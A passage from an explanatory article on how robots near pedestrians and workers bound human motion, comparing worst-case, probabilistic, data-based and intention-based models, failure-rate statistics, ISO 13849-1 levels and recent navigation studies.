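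The models can also be combined. About a third of the bell-curve circle is further ahead than she could get at 1.6 m/s, so a robot that relies on both assumptions can ignore that part.

### She turns back

Just after the robot makes its forecast, the woman remembers she left her phone in a café. She takes half a second to turn round, then walks back at 1.4 m/s. Two seconds after the forecast, she is 2.1 metres behind her starting point and 4.9 metres from where the robot expected her.

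**Any possible motion.** The guarantee holds, because she is still inside the disc.

Under the **rule of conduct** model, the guarantee also holds here as long as the pedestrian stays on her side of the kerb. If she steps into the road to get around somebody, the guarantee no longer applies.

**Probability distribution.** She is outside the circle, which the 5% allowance permits. But under this bell curve, an error of at least 4.9 metres has a probability of about one in 700 billion billion, so a single turn like hers is strong evidence that the curve is wrong. The 95% figure may still hold, since other people may stay closer to the forecast than the curve implies, but stricter figures won't. If one walker in a hundred turns back like this, a 2.15-metre circle meant to contain 99.99% of positions will miss every walker who does, and so fail at least 100 times as often as it should.

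With a **margin measured from data**, her turn also falls under the 5% allowance for movement outside the margin, provided that people turned back about as often in the recordings. The guarantee doesn't limit how far outside the margin she may be. It is void if she turned because the robot startled her and nobody in the recordings met a robot.

**Inferred intention.** The guarantee is void whether or not the robot had ruled out the shop, because neither wedge covers the area behind the pedestrian. The designers could add the café as a third goal, but the three wedges would cover 16 m², the same area as under the rule of conduct. A person who walks diagonally between the bus stop and the shop is also outside both wedges, although Bansal and colleagues' method can allow for that.

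Forecasting software could try to detect the turn from her acceleration. *SANDO* (2026) describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles. The planner tracks acceleration because a constant-velocity model can't represent a person stopping or turning. But it leaves acceleration out of its forecast, because the position error caused by an error in acceleration grows with the square of the time, as it did for the factory arm.

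### Ten departures a day

Suppose the robot meets 200 people a day and uses a 95% region for each. On average, ten of them will leave their regions. If the encounters are independent, all 200 people will stay inside their regions on about one day in 28,000.

To reduce this to one departure a year, the permitted error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.0014%. The bell-curve circle would then cover 17.6 m², more than the half-disc. A margin measured from data would need at least 72,999 recorded walks.

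Not every departure leads to a collision. The person may have stepped away from the robot, the robot may be somewhere else, or it may still have time to brake. Suppose one departure in 20 puts somebody in the robot's path, and the robot fails to stop in one in ten of those cases. Ten departures a day would then lead to one contact every 20 days on average, which is still far too many. Each of the two fractions also needs separate evidence.

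Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, measured both departures and contacts. They simulated a wheeled robot passing a moving cube 300 times with an error margin and 300 times without. With the margin, a departure meant that the clearance fell short of the forecast by more than the margin. This happened in 1.0% of forecasts, and the robot touched the cube in 4 runs. Without the margin, any shortfall counted as a departure. This happened in 52.6% of forecasts, but the robot touched the cube in only 30 runs. The margin added 0.68 seconds to an average trip of about 22 seconds.

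The team also compared five ways of setting the margin, all aiming for a 5% departure rate, on the same 248 recorded runs.

| How the margin is set | Average margin | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 53 cm | 0.99% |
| Cantelli's inequality | 43 cm | 2.01% |
| Fixed, from 50 other runs | 21 cm | 5.40% |
| Ranking of the latest errors | 21 cm | 9.99% |
| Bell curve | 18 cm | 12.68% |

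The two inequalities hold for any error distribution, so they give wide margins. The bell curve gave the narrowest margin and missed its target by the most.

Even the widest margin, the Markov margin, failed when the cube's behaviour changed. In each run, the cube moved regularly at first and then began to speed up and slow down at random. The margin failed in all 299 valid runs for forecasts made at that moment and looking 1.6 seconds ahead. The software calculates the margin from the last 20 errors, which were probably small while the cube moved regularly. So a robot with a departure rate of 1% can still be wrong nearly every time somebody turns back.

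### Showing that something is rare

If a robot runs for n hours without a failure, its designers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. This is because a system with a failure rate of r per hour has a probability of e^(−rn) of running for n hours without a failure, and that probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) reports no collisions in 300 simulated trials, which by the same rule supports a collision rate below about 1% per trial. Timeouts rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser, so in some of those trials the robot avoided collisions but didn't finish its task in time.

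To support a rate of one failure in ten million hours, designers need about 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would take just over eight years to log that many. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

Designers can reduce testing by dividing the claim into parts. If a collision happens only when two independent protections both fail, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, then about 3,000 tests of the first and 30,000 of the second support the combined figure of 1 in 10 million. But the protections may not be independent. Low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera can disable both the forecast and the emergency brake.

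Machine-safety standards contain similar figures, but these measure how often safety controls fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as the sensors, logic and switches that stop a robot arm. It sets five performance levels. Level d requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e less than one per ten million. Engineers calculate these rates from component reliability, redundancy, and how well the system detects its own faults.

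A dangerous failure in this sense stops the safety function from working, such as a relay sticking so that the arm doesn't stop. A worker running at the arm faster than 1.6 m/s doesn't count as a failure of the control system, even if the arm hits them. The arm could still meet level e if this happened once every 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as level e permits dangerous failures. Meeting the standard shows that the arm will reliably carry out its calculation, but the calculation can still be wrong about how people move.

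### Less conservatism without assuming more about people

A productive robot doesn't have to have a weak guarantee, because its designers can improve the robot instead of narrowing the human action bound.

Faster braking is the simplest example. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm that took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 85 centimetres in that time. Halving the stopping time would reduce that part of the required separation to 50 centimetres, with no change in what the worker may do. If the delivery robot only needs to look one second ahead instead of two, the disc around the pedestrian shrinks from 32 to 8 m².

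Better sensing helps less in this example. If the robot knows her position only to within 30 centimetres, the disc grows to 38 m². Reducing the error to 5 centimetres shrinks it to 33 m².

By allowing soft contact, SARA shield let the arm do more under the same bound on human actions, but its guarantee no longer rules out a moving arm hitting the person.

The robot can also plan around what it will see later. If it must fix its path now, it has to avoid all 32 m². But after one second it will know which way the woman has gone, and from there she can reach only 8 m² in the next second. The robot can therefore enter part of the disc as long as it can still avoid her whatever she does. The worst-case safety game already accounts for these later observations, so a robot using it can be much less cautious than one that avoids the whole disc.

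*HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version to a drone. The places the drone could reach may overlap with those the person could reach, but must never lie entirely inside them, so the drone always has somewhere to go. In simulation, the drone reached its goal faster when it looked further ahead, taking 7.53 seconds on average when it looked 0.5 seconds ahead, 4.17 seconds at 1 second and 3.52 seconds at 1.5 seconds. It stayed at least half a metre from the person in every run.

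The drone's proof covers only the next control step, a fortieth of a second. To guarantee safety beyond that, the team has to assume that the software will always find another safe command. It did so in all normal test runs, but nobody has proved that it always will. The proof also assumes that no body part moves faster than 1 m/s, which is slower than an ordinary walk. The resulting sets of predicted positions still contained every body position in the recordings, but they include a large allowance for the size of the body and the drone.

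Hu's belief-space filter also plans for what the car will learn, but part of its gain comes from assuming a narrower range of human actions, which weakens the guarantee.

A robot may also be too cautious because its designers found only part of the safe set. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks on exact reachability calculations so that a robot can estimate the safe set for new surroundings as it drives. Each network learns only a nonnegative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle. A network error therefore can't make the inside of a detected obstacle count as safe, but it can still misclassify a robot as safe when it is moving too fast to stop. Robots using these networks avoided collisions better than ones with hand-designed safety rules.

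### Human models compared on the same task

Few studies test several human models with the same robot, and those that do usually change other things too. In a study that comes close to changing only the human model, Schaefer and colleagues replayed 50 recorded human movements near a simulated drone and made the forecasts inaccurate by letting the person's velocity drift.

| What the safety rule assumes | Stayed 0.5 m away (one / two people) | Average time to goal (one / two) |
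|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 92% / 91% | 3.96 s / 3.56 s |
| The person stands still | 90% / 89% | 4.17 s / 3.86 s |
| The person keeps the same velocity | 92% / 89% | 4.19 s / 3.75 s |
| The person follows a learned forecast | 90% / 89% | 4.12 s / 3.74 s |
| Any motion within speed and acceleration limits | 100% / 100% | 4.19 s / 3.87 s |

The worst-case model was the safest and hardly slower than the others. This is good evidence that worst-case assumptions need not slow a robot that has room to manoeuvre. In a corridor two metres wide with a low ceiling, the same drone still kept clear of the person in every run but reached its goal in only 82%.

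The forecasts may not have caused the poor results in the middle rows. Even with a perfect forecast, the drone stayed clear of one person in 94% of runs, the same rate as the drone with no safety rule. The worst-case drone also used a different kind of constraint, so the table compares whole methods rather than forecasts alone. Its 50 successful runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

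Huang and colleagues compared ways of setting the error margin for a robot that moved through a simulated crowd of ten and replanned every quarter of a second. A fixed margin covered people's paths 82% of the time, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 100 runs, taking 11.3 seconds on average. A cautious adaptive margin raised coverage to 96%, but the robot took 13.0 seconds and succeeded in 96 runs. The difference in success could be chance, but higher coverage brought no visible gain in safety, as in the team's other comparison.

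Real people complicate the comparison further. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, working in pairs, build towers of blocks in a space 3.5 by 3.5 metres while a robot drove among them at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot used five models of human behaviour in turn. It ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep their current velocity, used a neural network's forecast, or assumed they would cooperate in avoiding collisions.

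Assuming constant velocity gave the most accurate forecasts at both test sites, with average errors of 1.15 and 0.93 metres over 4.8 seconds. But better accuracy did not make the teams more productive. Teams were more productive with the robot that ignored people than with the robots that used the neural network or assumed cooperation, although people felt less comfortable with it than with the neural network robot. Stratton and colleagues point out that forecasts with the same average error can have very different effects. A robot that underestimates someone's speed may start to cross in front of them and then block their way.

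The results gave little support to the assumption that people cooperate. At both sites, the robot did more to avoid collisions than the people did. At the site with the 25-kilogram robot, people on average moved slightly towards a collision, perhaps because a robot that small is easy to ignore. They gave way a little at the site with the 227-kilogram robot. The study measured productivity and comfort, so it can't show which model is safest. But it suggests that any guarantee relying on people to step aside should be tested with the actual robot.

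An older paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), found a possible drawback of adapting to each person. In its experiment, a defensive robot working beside people took 36.2% longer to finish the task than a selfish one. With both robots, the number of safety stops fell over repeated trials as people learned to keep out of the way. With a robot that kept updating its model of its partner, the stops increased at first and then levelled off, perhaps because people found it harder to adapt to a robot whose behaviour kept changing.
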